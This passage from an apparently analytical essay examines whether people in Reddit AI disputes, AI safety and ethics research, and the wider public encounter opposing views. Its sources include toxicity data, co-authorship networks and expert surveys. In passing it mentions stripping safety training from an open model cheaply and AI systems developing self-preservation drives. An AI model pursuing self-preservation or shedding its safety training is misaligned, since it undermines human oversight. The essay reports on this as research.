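Moderation may explain part of the gap in toxicity between the dispute communities and the general ones. Zhang and colleagues left out posts marked as removed or deleted, which made up 31 per cent of posts in the general communities but only 8 per cent in the dispute communities. Moderators of r/ChatGPT and similar subreddits may have taken down more of the insults. This is unlikely to account for the whole gap, because about three in five of the general communities' missing posts would have to have been toxic for their rate to reach 30 per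 cent.

The toxicity rate in the dispute communities rose from 24.3 per cent in 2023 to 30.3 per cent in 2024. After that it stayed between 26.7 and 35.2 per cent every month, while the general communities never reached 8 per cent. In March 2025, OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and users posted many pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Posts about the dispute rose by 141 per cent that month, but the toxicity rate barely changed.

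Even at a steady rate, there were many more hostile posts because the communities grew so fast. After cleaning, the data contain 124 posts from the dispute communities in January 2023 and 4,712 in January 2026, with at least 1,250 of the latter toxic. The set of communities also changed. More than a third of the posts analysed came from r/antiai, which did not exist until March 2025. The trend therefore describes the subreddits as a whole and does not show that any one community or person became angrier.

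### Who posts on both sides

The insults show that each side knows about the other, as in the Dutch dispute over Zwarte Piet. They are also consistent with Keuchenius and colleagues' view that conflict with outsiders holds such groups together. They show much less about what members have heard from the other side. Someone who mocks "antis" in a post may have argued with them for hours in r/aiwars, or may only have seen screenshots.

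No known study reports how many people take part in both pro-AI and anti-AI communities, which is the most useful missing number. Zhang and colleagues had most of the data they would need, since they matched posts to 175,246 accounts and identified each account's main subreddit, but they did not publish a count of accounts that had posted on both sides.

Such a count would be hard to interpret, because 73 per cent of the accounts across the 25 subreddits had posted only once and so could not appear in two communities. A low overlap among all accounts would mostly reflect this. A researcher would have to look at accounts that had posted several times, and compare their overlap with what chance would produce given the size of each community.

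Overlap in posting would also miss the people who only read or comment. It would mix friendly visits with hostile ones, as a network of mentions does, because a supporter of AI who posts in r/antiai has probably gone there to argue. The data also don't show what members read on X, in newspapers or in unrelated subreddits. For example, an illustrator who posts daily in r/ArtistHate may also belong to a video game subreddit where half the members like image generators.

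### Bans and closed debates

Subreddits can also separate people through moderation, which is distinct from personalisation and users' choices of whom to follow. Volunteer moderators write each subreddit's rules, remove posts and ban accounts. A banned user can usually still read a public subreddit but cannot post or comment there, so a ban mainly affects what other users see.

Some of these bans depend on where a person has posted. In 2023, according to Zhang and colleagues, the moderators of one anti-AI subreddit announced that they were banning pro-AI users by hand because the bots that normally did this were not working. In 2026, someone in a pro-AI subreddit asked why the community did not use a bot to ban members of anti-AI subreddits. These bots typically check an account's history for activity in listed communities, regardless of what the person said there. An opponent of AI who argued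 in a pro-AI subreddit could therefore be banned from an anti-AI one.

A ban of this kind excludes people because they are outsiders, which is close to the distrust that Nguyen considers essential to an echo chamber. It also makes overlap harder to interpret, since few people can post in both camps if the camps ban each other's members. But the evidence consists of two posts, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how many communities use such bots or how many people the bots have banned.

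Some posts in pro-AI communities suggested reporting opponents to Reddit's administrators or organising votes against them, and some in anti-AI communities described reporting AI-generated images as spam, but such posts were rare. The researchers read 25 posts from the two sides that their model had labelled as harassment or pressure. Ten described or proposed a concrete action, seven complained of harassment by the other side, and the other eight only expressed anger or commented on opponents.

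A more ordinary way to keep opponents out is to forbid debate. r/DefendingAIArt does this and sends anyone who wants to argue to r/aiwars. Supporters of AI can read both, but those who read only r/DefendingAIArt will see opponents described by their critics and will rarely see them reply. People often have good reasons for wanting such a forum, since it lets them talk about pictures without having the same argument about AI each time.

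### Rules about AI images

Rules on AI-generated content are much more common than bans on opponents, and many of the communities that have them are not about AI. Vice reported early bans on AI art in r/Illustration, r/DigitalArt and r/Dune, a subreddit for fans of the science fiction series. *AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2024) found that subreddits with rules about AI were more likely to be about art or celebrities than subreddits with only other rules.

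Members sometimes force moderators to ban AI content. The moderators of r/twinpeaks, for fans of David Lynch's television series, had allowed AI-generated pictures. According to 404 Media's *Pissed Off Fans Flooded the Twin Peaks Reddit With AI Slop*, members protested by filling the subreddit with such pictures, and the moderators gave in and banned AI art and text in the style of ChatGPT. The ban also covered screenshots of Google's AI search results, which the moderators said were often wrong.

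Some pro-AI communities also restrict what members can post. In *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) classified the policies of 80 subreddits for creative work. Some banned AI images, and others allowed them under certain conditions. r/aianimeart accepted only images made with AI, and r/aiArt forbade members to question whether an image was AI-made.

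All these rules govern what people post, and most do not forbid opinions about AI. A member of r/DigitalArt who likes image generators can obey the ban and stay. But the rules push AI images into other communities, and people tend to go where the pictures they like are posted. Liu and colleagues note that restrictions on AI content often concentrate discussion of AI in communities devoted to it. Illustrators in other communities then have fewer chances to meet people who use the tools well, and enthusiasts have fewer chances to hear from illustrators who lost work.

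### What happens to newcomers

The best evidence for this kind of sorting comes from *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (Matatov, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2024), which covers 57 art subreddits up to the end of 2023. In their rules or descriptions, 24 of the subreddits banned AI images, 33 did not mention them, and none explicitly allowed them.

Because software cannot reliably recognise AI images, the researchers searched the text and comments of image posts for 68 keywords. They then had a language model judge whether the poster had admitted using AI or a commenter had accused them of it. Admitted and suspected AI images made up less than 0.5 per cent of image posts in 2022 and 2023. The true share was probably higher, since people can use AI without mentioning it or being accused of it.

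People posting an image in a subreddit for the first time made about 7 per cent of all image posts, but about a quarter of those whose posters said they had used AI. The researchers then checked how many of these newcomers posted again in the same subreddit at least a month later.

| Newcomers who posted again after a month | AI images banned | No rule about AI |
|---|---|---|
| First image was admittedly made with AI | 8.6% | 17.8% |
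| All newcomers who posted an image | 23.5% | 18.7% |

In subreddits without a rule on AI, newcomers who arrived with an AI image were almost as likely to stay as other newcomers. In subreddits with a ban, they were a little over a third as likely to stay as other newcomers. The subreddits with a ban kept more newcomers overall (second row), so it is hard to argue that they were just worse at keeping people.

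Matatov and colleagues did not assign the rules at random, and they list several possible reasons for the gap. Moderators may have removed the image or banned the person who posted it, other members may have been unpleasant, or people who break a ban on AI images may never have cared much about the community. The researchers recorded the rules only once, and some bans probably began partway through the period, which would make their effect look smaller than it was. They also don't know where the departing newcomers went, or whether they kept reading the subreddit after they stopped posting.

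Matatov and colleagues also tracked the tone of comments in which users suspected someone of using AI. Between the first and last three months of 2023, the share of these comments that were negative rose from 39 to 42 per cent in subreddits that banned AI content, and from 28 to 51 per cent in those with no rule on it. One explanation they offer is that subreddits with bans controlled AI posts better. If so, a ban may reduce both the number of arguments and the contact between people who would have had them.

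People who do not use AI can also be suspected of using it. r/Art banned an artist over work that looked AI-generated, and Vice pointed out that the style was much older than the popular image generators. r/aiArt's rule against questioning an image's origin prevents such disputes, but it also prevents some scrutiny. The rule probably has little effect on exposure to opposing views, because it does not stop members from criticising AI itself.

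These findings only go up to 2023, before r/antiai existed and before image generators became as good as they are now. They are good evidence that rules can influence who stays in a community, but the study did not address whether the people who stay then see fewer opinions about AI that they dislike.

### Teachers and students

In *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students*, Yüce, Dai and colleagues (2026) counted contact between teachers and students, who disagree about AI, although neither group is simply for or against it. They collected posts and comments about AI from 26 education subreddits between November 2022 and April 2026, and kept about 253,000 after removing irrelevant ones. Teachers and students mostly have their own subreddits. In r/Professors, for example, teachers wrote about 91 per cent of the posts and comments whose authors the researchers could classify.

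A language model classified each person as a teacher or a student based on up to five of their posts or comments. The researchers called a thread mixed if it included at least one teacher and one student. Of 67,682 threads, 17.4 per cent were mixed.

That figure makes the groups look more separate than they were, because many threads contained only one post or comment about AI and so could not be mixed. Among threads with at least two, Yüce and colleagues report 11,804 mixed, 9,181 with only teachers and 5,546 with only students, which means 44 per cent were mixed.

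Mistakes by the model could bias the figure the other way. Two people checked its labels for 200 users, half of them chosen as difficult cases. One agreed with the model 57 per cent of the time and the other 63 per cent, while they agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. If the model mistakes one professor for a student in a conversation between professors, the thread is counted as mixed, so random errors tend to exaggerate contact between the two groups.

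The groups often met over unpleasant subjects. About a third of mixed threads were about software that claims to detect AI writing, including false accusations based on it, or about the punishment of students for using AI. Students started 68 per cent of the mixed threads where the researchers knew the starter's role. In a typical one, a student asked for help and several teachers replied once each.

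In mixed threads, which included both teachers and students, 40.7 per cent of replies between people with known roles went from one group to the other. Teachers replied to students 17,904 times, and students replied to teachers 11,063 times. Only 22.9 per cent of mixed threads had replies in both directions, so much of the contact resembled advice more than debate. Mixed threads had a median of six posts and comments, compared with three in threads with only teachers and two in threads with only students.

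The two groups were about equally negative in tone, but they were not necessarily attacking each other. A wrongly accused student and a professor who thinks the accusation was unfair will both write gloomily, even though they agree. In threads about punishment, the tone improved slightly more often than it worsened as replies went deeper.

Disputes about cheating give teachers and students a practical reason to meet, which supporters and opponents of AI art may not have. A student can't settle an accusation by talking only to other students, but an illustrator can dislike image generators without ever talking to someone who uses them. The education findings show that people with separate subreddits can still meet often, but they don't measure how often members of r/antiai and r/DefendingAIArt meet.

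### Posts that a keyword search misses

Yüce and colleagues collected their material by searching for "AI" and the names of tools such as ChatGPT and Turnitin. If a student writes "my professor says ChatGPT wrote my essay" and a professor replies "ask to see the evidence", the search returns only the student's comment. The method therefore probably undercounts contact between students and professors.

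Zhang and colleagues measured how much a keyword search can miss by testing two versions on 382 posts sampled by hand from the dispute communities. The strict version kept a post if it contained a phrase common in the dispute, such as "AI slop", "AI bro" or "luddite", or a general term for AI together with a word that suggested the dispute. It kept 113 posts (29.6 per cent), and the looser version kept 156 (40.8 per cent). They decided to collect every post from the chosen subreddits instead.

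The rest of the posts often depended for their meaning on the subreddit's name, a picture, a joke or something every member already knew. In r/antiai, for example, members would understand a screenshot titled "they're at it again". Members spell out less when the group takes more for granted, so a keyword search may work worst in the communities that echo chamber researchers most want to study.

The 29.6 per cent figure is for one list of words in communities where nearly everyone knows the subject. A plain search for "AI" might do better, especially in a general subreddit where people have to explain the subject. The calculation also counts every post in a dispute community as relevant, although a few may be about something else.

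The choice of search terms can also favour one side. Liu and colleagues searched creative subreddits for the names of AI tools, AI-related concepts and image-making techniques. In a hand-coded sample of 810 conversations about AI, 46.0 per cent were about getting the tools to work and 11.5 per cent were about ethics, including copyright and jobs. The search suited their purpose, which was to find out how people learn to use AI, but these percentages are not a reliable measure of how much artists on Reddit care about each topic. People who use a tool name it constantly, while those who hate it may just call the result garbage. The sample also included subreddits devoted to particular tools, such as r/StableDiffusion.

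Searching for formal terms can make discussion on a platform look calmer than it is. *Cross-Platform Framing of AI Ethics* (2025) describes Reddit's discussion of AI ethics as balanced and close to neutral, and Twitter's as polarised. It relies on a few hundred posts found with phrases such as "AI responsibility" and "algorithmic bias", and gives the sample as 300 posts per platform in one place and 200 in another. People who regard users of image generators as thieves are unlikely to write phrases like "tech accountability", so the search would miss most of the toxic posts that Zhang and colleagues counted.

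Collecting whole communities has a drawback too, because it finds only people who went looking for the dispute. Zhang and colleagues considered r/gamedev, for people who make video games, and r/changemyview, where people invite others to change their minds, but excluded both because AI was not their focus. Members of either might see both sides of the argument in a single thread. The researchers collected every post in the 21 dispute communities, but dropped about half of them before measuring toxicity because they had no text below the title. Many of these were probably pictures and memes, which a keyword search also misses.

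## Separation among AI specialists

Researchers who study the risks of AI face the same charge as the Reddit communities. Bristow and colleagues collected complaints from both main research camps. People in AI ethics describe the safety community as a cloistered group of mostly highly educated white men who mistake their own outlook for an impartial one. People in AI safety complain that their critics in ethics insult them and dismiss recent advances without serious argument. Researchers have tested some of these claims using forum posts, co-author lists, the text of papers and surveys of experts.

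### LessWrong before and after ChatGPT

LessWrong is a forum about careful reasoning that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, and it has been a main meeting place for people worried about advanced AI for more than a decade. Researchers collected its posts tagged "ai-risk" and "alignment" from the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after. After cleaning, they had 884 posts by about 450 authors.

The researchers read a small sample closely and saw two ways of writing about risk. "Abstract" posts were philosophical arguments about a future AI that pursues its own goals and destroys humanity. "Tangible" posts dealt with people misusing existing systems, such as a demonstration that anyone could strip the safety training from an open model for less than $200. To sort the rest, the researchers wrote 32 example sentences for each style. Software compared the meaning of each post with these examples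 and assigned it to the style it resembled more. The researchers also sorted 40 posts by hand. The software matched the label they agreed on 85 per cent of the time, while any two human coders agreed with each other about 80 per cent of the time.

The share of tangible posts rose from 28.5 per cent in the year before ChatGPT to 39.5 per cent in the year after. A smaller and less certain rise followed the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. The researchers concluded that the forum had shifted its attention without splitting into camps, because most authors wrote across the whole range of risks.

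The main figure behind that conclusion cannot be right as described. The researchers report that up to 94 per cent of authors had written at least one post in each style. But at most 39.5 per cent of the posts, or about 350, were tangible, so no more than about 350 of the 450 authors can have written one. The calculation may have counted ambiguous posts towards both styles. When the researchers kept only the clearest examples of each style, the overlap fell to 2.3 per cent. That figure is also misleading, because authors wrote only two posts each on average, and few can have had the two posts needed to show both styles left after the filtering.

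The hand-sorting is better evidence. The coders often disagreed because many posts discussed both kinds of risk, which would be odd if the forum had divided into groups that each cared about only one.

Even so, forum members who write about different topics may hold the same opinions. One might write about terrorists using chatbots and another about runaway superintelligence, and both might think that AI is extremely dangerous and that most people outside the forum fail to see it. The researchers noted that posts in both styles shared a concern with catastrophe. They did not record whether each author thought the danger was large or small, and neither category clearly covers concerns such as biased policing or illustrators' lost income.

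A forum can therefore be united and still insular, and some of LessWrong's rules might make it insular. Moderators review every newcomer's first contribution, and members' votes count for more if others have voted for their writing. These rules may only keep out careless posts, or they may also let long-standing members bury views they dislike. A researcher could test this by comparing the votes for sceptical and alarmed posts of similar quality, but the LessWrong team did not make this comparison.

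*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), an ethnography of the wider safety community, gives some support to the suspicion of insularity. Ahmed and colleagues described close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and warned that everyone might come to think alike. Their account shows how such a group could close itself off but does not measure how far this one has.

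### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025) conducted the largest study of the gap between AI safety and AI ethics research, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "red teaming", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". They then used a language model to remove papers that were not about either field, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

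The researchers called a paper "pure" if it contained terms from only one of the two lists and "mixed" if it contained terms from both. They labelled each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers. Next, they linked authors who had written a paper together. They left out anyone with only one paper in the collection because the network would otherwise have been too sparse to analyse. This removed 78 per cent of the authors and left 4,564.

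Their main result is that 83.1 per cent of links joined two authors from the same field, a measure of homophily. The figure was 73.5 per cent for links involving a safety author and 68.2 per cent for those involving an ethics author. These three percentages are exactly consistent if the calculation covers only these two groups. In that case, about 17 per cent of links crossed between the fields, compared with roughly 49 per cent if authors had chosen partners at random.

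The gap is large, but some of it comes from how authors are labeled. If a pure safety author and a pure ethics author wrote a paper together, it would have to contain a term from at least one list, so at least one of them would become mixed. Under the published definition, no link could join a pure safety author to a pure ethics author. Since Roytburg and Miller did find such links, they must have assigned a field to at least some mixed authors for this calculation.

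That makes the result less automatic but does not remove the problem. Joint papers still count towards the labels of everyone who wrote them, so two people who wrote all their papers together will always have the same label. The Bluesky researchers had a similar difficulty because they used people's reposts both to judge their stance and to link them. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with versions in which they had shuffled the labels or the links, and found far higher homophily in the real one. But shuffling also breaks the connection between joint papers and labels, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from that connection.

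Of the 4,564 authors, 51 per cent were mixed. This fits poorly with the idea of two closed circles, although the figure may overstate how many people work in both fields, because an author with ten papers has many more chances to use a word from the second list than an author with two. Among authors with a single paper, whom Roytburg and Miller left out, only about 9 per cent were mixed.

### Bridges and paths

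Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking individual safety authors to individual ethics authors. The 1 per cent of authors with the most co-authors appeared in 58.0 per cent of these chains, and the top 5 per cent appeared in 88.1 per cent. Roytburg and Miller concluded that contact between the fields is fragile because it depends on a few people.

Contact between the two groups depends on a few people, but so does contact between almost any two groups of researchers. When Roytburg and Miller gave authors random labels, the top 1 per cent of authors still lay on 52.9 per cent of the co-authorship chains between the two groups, and the top 5 per cent on 86.4 per cent. Some people write papers with dozens of colleagues, and most short chains run through them.

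The chain lengths suggest a modest gap. The table shows the share of author pairs connected within a given number of steps, where one step is a shared paper.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, an ethics author was slightly more likely to reach a given safety author than another ethics author. Only 16.9 per cent of ethics–safety pairs were connected within that distance, compared with the 21.5 per cent expected if the labels were random, and Roytburg and Miller treat this as confirmation of a schism. The main contrast in the table, however, is between safety authors, who are tightly connected, and everyone else. At seven steps, the difference between ethics–safety pairs and the same-field average was no longer statistically significant.

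The study's most important limit is that co-authorship records who works together, not who reads whom. An ethics researcher might read every major safety paper, teach them to students and cite them critically without writing a paper with a safety researcher. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations because a citation can mean anything from admiration to a passing mention. They say that their findings concern social and institutional separation, which need not mean a lack of shared ideas. They also left out preprints and blog posts, where a good deal of safety work first appears.

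### What the papers discuss

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) came closer to measuring whether the fields address each other. They collected 1,775 papers from the two leading AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model read the full text of nearly all of them and scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how far it engaged with the other field's positions and, separately, on how far it combined the concerns of both.

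The scores placed 95.4 per cent of the papers in a category called "disengagement". Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 acknowledged the other field while keeping to their own agenda, 59 tried to connect the two, and 32 attacked the other field. Attacks were more common in ethics papers, and attempts to connect the fields were more common in safety papers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tension between the fields, but their scores cannot detect a refusal. A paper gets the lowest score for engagement if it never mentions the other field, and most papers have no reason to. Someone who measures racial bias in a loan-approval system, for example, would gain little by discussing superintelligence. The 95.4 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that the two literatures are developing separately, but weak evidence that researchers avoid each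 other on purpose.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that AI ethics and AI safety researchers shared concerns about opaque systems, results that others could not reproduce, and inadequate regulation. Ethics papers mostly dealt with injustice and harm that had already occurred, while safety papers dealt with harm that more capable systems might cause.

### What the experts had heard of

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) reports a survey in which 111 experts answered questions about their knowledge and beliefs. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Most of the 1,090 people who received the survey by email had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Most of the safety researchers came through a fellowship programme that also funded the survey.

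Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning. The safety ideas included "instrumental convergence", the claim that capable systems will tend to seek things like self-preservation whatever their final goal, and "scalable oversight", methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. About 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 58 per cent said the same of scalable oversight. The safety researchers, in turn, knew somewhat less than the others about technical machine learning.

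Field found that beliefs fell into two clusters. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we could always turn them off and that catastrophic risks were overstated. Others expected AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. People who knew AI safety concepts leaned towards the second cluster. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

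This looks like one of Nguyen's epistemic bubbles. Field suggests as much, proposing that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. There are several reasons for caution:

- Most of the links are weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other.
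- Cause could run in the opposite direction, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.
- Knowing a term is different from knowing the idea. While 63 per cent were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation would emerge in advanced AIs, which is close to what the term means.
- The survey did not test whether worried respondents knew the best arguments of sceptics or the central ideas of AI ethics, so it can show a gap in knowledge on only one side of that dispute.

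Field also asked respondents to read one of four short texts, three warning about advanced technology and one ordinary news article about AI. Their opinions barely changed, which Field took as a sign of robust worldviews. But only 87 people continued past the reading, leaving about 22 readers per text, too few to detect a small change. A few minutes of reading is also a poor test of how years in a different research community might change someone's views.

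Only about one in ten people answered the survey, and those interested in safety were probably more likely to do so. The averages for safety researchers appear to be based on seven people, since they are all exact multiples of one-seventh. Self-selection can strongly affect results on this subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience at a Harvard event with AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The researchers' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe was 5 per cent, while the audience's median before the event was between 40 and 60 per cent. Slightly different wording and more than two years of progress in AI may account for some of the difference, but people who attend an event about a danger are also more likely to believe in it.

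### Disagreement after contact

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The concerned group, all experts in relevant subjects, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with strong records of predicting world events, put it at 0.12 per cent. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reports that the two groups hardly converged. This suggests that they did not disagree simply because they had not heard each other.

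That result suggests that ignorance of the other side's views is not the main cause of this disagreement. It could fit Nguyen's account of an echo chamber, in which contact doesn't change minds because people distrust the source. It also fits a simpler explanation, that people can understand each other and still judge an unprecedented event differently. The two groups were not safety and ethics researchers, so we can't infer from this result whether those researchers would agree after similar contact.

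Koçak and colleagues looked for the source of such disagreements in 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a series of interviews, many of them about AI. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into steps and find where optimists and pessimists contradicted each other. On existential risk, 40 per cent of the basic contradictions concerned what causes what, 26 per cent forecasts, 19 per cent current facts and 11 per cent values. Facts made up a larger share of the steps in the arguments, at 39 per cent.

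These guests on a popular podcast mostly disagreed about what would follow from the facts, such as whether capable systems will arrive slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. If each side lived in its own information bubble, we would expect more disagreement about the facts themselves. But the guests are prominent people used to answering critics, and one host chose them all, so ordinary researchers may know less about the other side.

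### Two camps or many

Bristow and colleagues call the two-camp picture a "false binary", though they accept that there are real differences. Safety researchers think it much more likely that people could lose control of AI, and they tend to weigh harms by the number of people affected, including future generations. Ethics researchers give priority to those who already bear most of the burden. But both groups distrust technology companies and support many of the same rules. People also disagree about open models, the pace of progress and whether a global race is under way, and their answers often don't follow the division between the camps. Bristow and colleagues also identify security specialists, open-source developers, accelerationists and others who belong to neither camp, and note that both sides of the question of runaway AI include people from the political left and right.

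Specialists can hold varied opinions even if their working relationships fall into two clusters, so the network results need not contradict this. Roytburg and Miller used two lists of words, so they could find two fields and a mixture of the two, but not a third field. Their links show who works together, and co-authors can disagree about nearly everything on Bristow and colleagues' list.

Field's survey gives some support to both positions. The two clusters suggest that beliefs about control and catastrophe tend to go together. But the clusters group beliefs rather than people, and Field does not report how many respondents fit neatly into either. Of those surveyed, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that those risks were generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, so they held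 one belief from each cluster. The view that some AIs may deserve moral consideration barely correlated with the other beliefs.

Brooks and Dupuis identified five worldviews among accounts on X, which also suggests that there are more than two camps. Bristow and colleagues go further and say that traditional and social media overstate the conflict, which is plausible, but they did not measure it. On balance, the evidence suggests that research is organised into roughly two camps but that individual researchers' beliefs do not fit that division well.

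### Specialisation without an echo chamber

Heart surgeons and dermatologists rarely write papers together, publish in different journals and seldom discuss each other's work. A network of their co-authors would split sharply into two groups, and a language model would classify nearly all their papers as "disengagement". This separation comes from differences in training, equipment and patients, so it would not count as an echo chamber.

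Something similar probably explains much of the gap between AI safety and AI ethics. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in the two fields and related areas and interviewed 17. Those with technical backgrounds collaborated across disciplines less often and placed less value on research with human participants. Researchers gave mostly practical reasons for avoiding such research. They lacked time, money, access to participants or familiarity with the methods, and some felt pressure from supervisors and institutions. Several technical researchers criticised their own side for reducing complicated harms to a single score. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to unite safety and ethics, so their respondents are probably more open to the other field than most researchers.

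Differences in vocabulary can make the separation look larger than it is. Roytburg and Miller observe that "interpretability" and "transparency" both concern systems whose workings are hidden, and that "scalable oversight" and "accountability" both concern human supervision. Yet their method counts "interpretability" and "scalable oversight" as safety terms and the other two as ethics terms. Two researchers working on almost the same problem could be assigned to different fields because they use different words for it. Different words can also separate researchers in practice, since a person who searches for one term will miss papers that use only the other.

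None of these studies compared the gap between safety and ethics with the gap between two ordinary neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and language processing. Roytburg and Miller compared the gap they measured with random mixing, but no science comes close to mixing randomly. We therefore can't tell whether safety and ethics researchers are more separate than specialists normally are.

Specialisation can still do harm, however, because safety and ethics researchers compete to define the same problem, advise the same governments and seek some of the same money. A safety researcher who has never encountered a good argument about present harms is in an epistemic bubble, even if the cause is having too much else to read. An echo chamber would also involve distrust, and the best evidence of that comes from the grievances that Bristow and colleagues collected rather than from the network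 data. Some ethics researchers trace the whole safety agenda to eugenics, and some safety researchers dismiss the other side's concerns as political "pet issues". Someone who accepts either claim has a reason to discount the other field's papers before reading them. Bristow and colleagues present these claims as stereotypes in public debate and do not estimate how many researchers believe them.

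## The public's exposure to opinions about AI

Most people who come across opinions about AI have never posted in r/antiai or written a paper on AI safety. They hear about AI from television news, relatives, or videos that appear in their feeds among unrelated ones. Researchers have mostly studied this wider public through surveys of people's media use and their views on AI.

### Where people could meet the argument

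Surveys of media use usually ask about news or politics in general. In *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information*, Shin (2026) analysed a survey of 2,954 American adults from October 2025. In the week before the survey, more than seven in ten had got political information from traditional media, such as newspapers and television, a similar share from social media, and about two in ten from AI chatbots. Among adults under 30, 89 per cent had used social media for this purpose and 62 per cent traditional media. Among those aged 65 and over, 62 per cent had used social media and 80 per cent traditional media.

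The AI Public Opinion Tracker at USC, a repeated survey by the University of South Carolina, questioned 1,051 American adults in December 2025. Television was still their leading source of news, with social media close behind. More people got news from Facebook and YouTube than from news websites. Worldwide, social media and video platforms have become the most widely used source of news. TechCentral.ie (2026) reports that 54 per cent of almost 100,000 people in 48 countries had used them for news in the previous week.

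These figures show where people could come across opinions about AI, but not whether they did, since someone can watch the news every evening and ignore every story about AI.

People can also use a source without trusting it. In Shin's data, 73 per cent of Republicans had used traditional media in the past week, but only about a quarter trusted it most of the time. Among Democrats, 81 per cent had used it and more than half trusted it most of the time. The same television report on AI could therefore reach both parties but persuade only one, which is the possibility that interests Nguyen.

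### Technology news and support for AI in 2020

The most careful survey evidence on media use and opinions of AI predates ChatGPT. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020, and 1,205 of them again that autumn. They asked how strongly people supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. They reversed the answers to the last question and averaged all three into a score from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support).

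Between the interviews, people who followed technology news nearly every day moved about 0.3 points further towards support than people who followed it less than a few times a month. The difference is a little under a third of a standard deviation, after adjusting for each person's score in March and for differences such as party, age, education and religious attendance.

Brewer and colleagues attribute the result to the tone of the news. They coded 114 stories about AI from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and television news. Of these, 55 per cent presented AI as a source of social progress and 33 per cent as a Pandora's box, a danger that people might not be able to contain. On this account, people who see more of the coverage move towards the view that appears in it more often.

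News coverage was not the only influence on people's views of AI. When interviewers asked what first came to mind about AI, 13 per cent of people mentioned a danger and 9 per cent a benefit, whereas the news leaned towards benefits. People who followed technology news were more likely to mention a benefit and more likely to mention a danger, which suggests they had come across both kinds of argument. Very few people mentioned both, but most answers were only a word or a short phrase.

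The link between news and support also depended on how much science fiction people watched. Among those who never watched it, regular followers of technology news had about the same predicted support as people who ignored the news (2.30 and 2.33). Among frequent viewers, news followers had higher predicted support than people who ignored it (2.89 and 2.40). Frequent viewers who also talked about technology regularly had much lower predicted support than those who never talked about it (1.77 and 2.65). Brewer and colleagues suggest that menacing robots are a better topic of conversation than helpful ones. They also warn against overinterpreting these combinations, which together explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in people's later scores.

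Separate questions covered learning about technology from magazines, documentaries, podcasts and social media, and none of these sources significantly predicted support for AI.

### More news, more worry

Yan, Morrow and colleagues (2024), in *The Origin of Public Concerns over AI-Supercharging Misinformation*, surveyed 1,001 Americans before that year's presidential election. Four in five were worried about AI spreading election misinformation. Using tools such as ChatGPT made little difference to how worried people were. In the published version of the paper, people who consumed more news, particularly on television, were more worried.

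This may be consistent with the 2020 result. A person can support funding for AI research and still fear fake videos of candidates, and election news in 2024 may have focused on the dangers.

The USC researchers also found that people who followed digital news more closely tended to be more sceptical of AI, and that no single media channel was decisive. However, frequent readers of digital news were also more likely to use AI, and frequent users tended to view it favourably. If the analysis compared people who used AI equally often, heavy news readers could be more sceptical than others who used it as often as they did, without being more sceptical overall.

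The USC researchers summarised opinions in an "AI Exposure Index", which measures attitudes rather than what people have seen. It averages answers about whether using AI at work is acceptable, whether AI benefits society and journalism, how far people trust its output and their own ability to recognise it, and how little they worry about its risks. The researchers split the scores at the median, classing 44.9 per cent of Americans as "AI-exposed" and 46.9 per cent as sceptical. They described this in their summary as a polarised structure, but a median split divides any population roughly in half, whatever its members think. In their appendix, they describe a broad continuum with most scores near the middle.

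Media use may matter less than trust in explaining people's opinions about AI. *Ingredients of "a confusing cocktail"* describes a survey of 981 American adults that tested four explanations of these opinions: trust, ways of coping with a perceived threat from AI, media use and knowledge. Trust was the strongest predictor.

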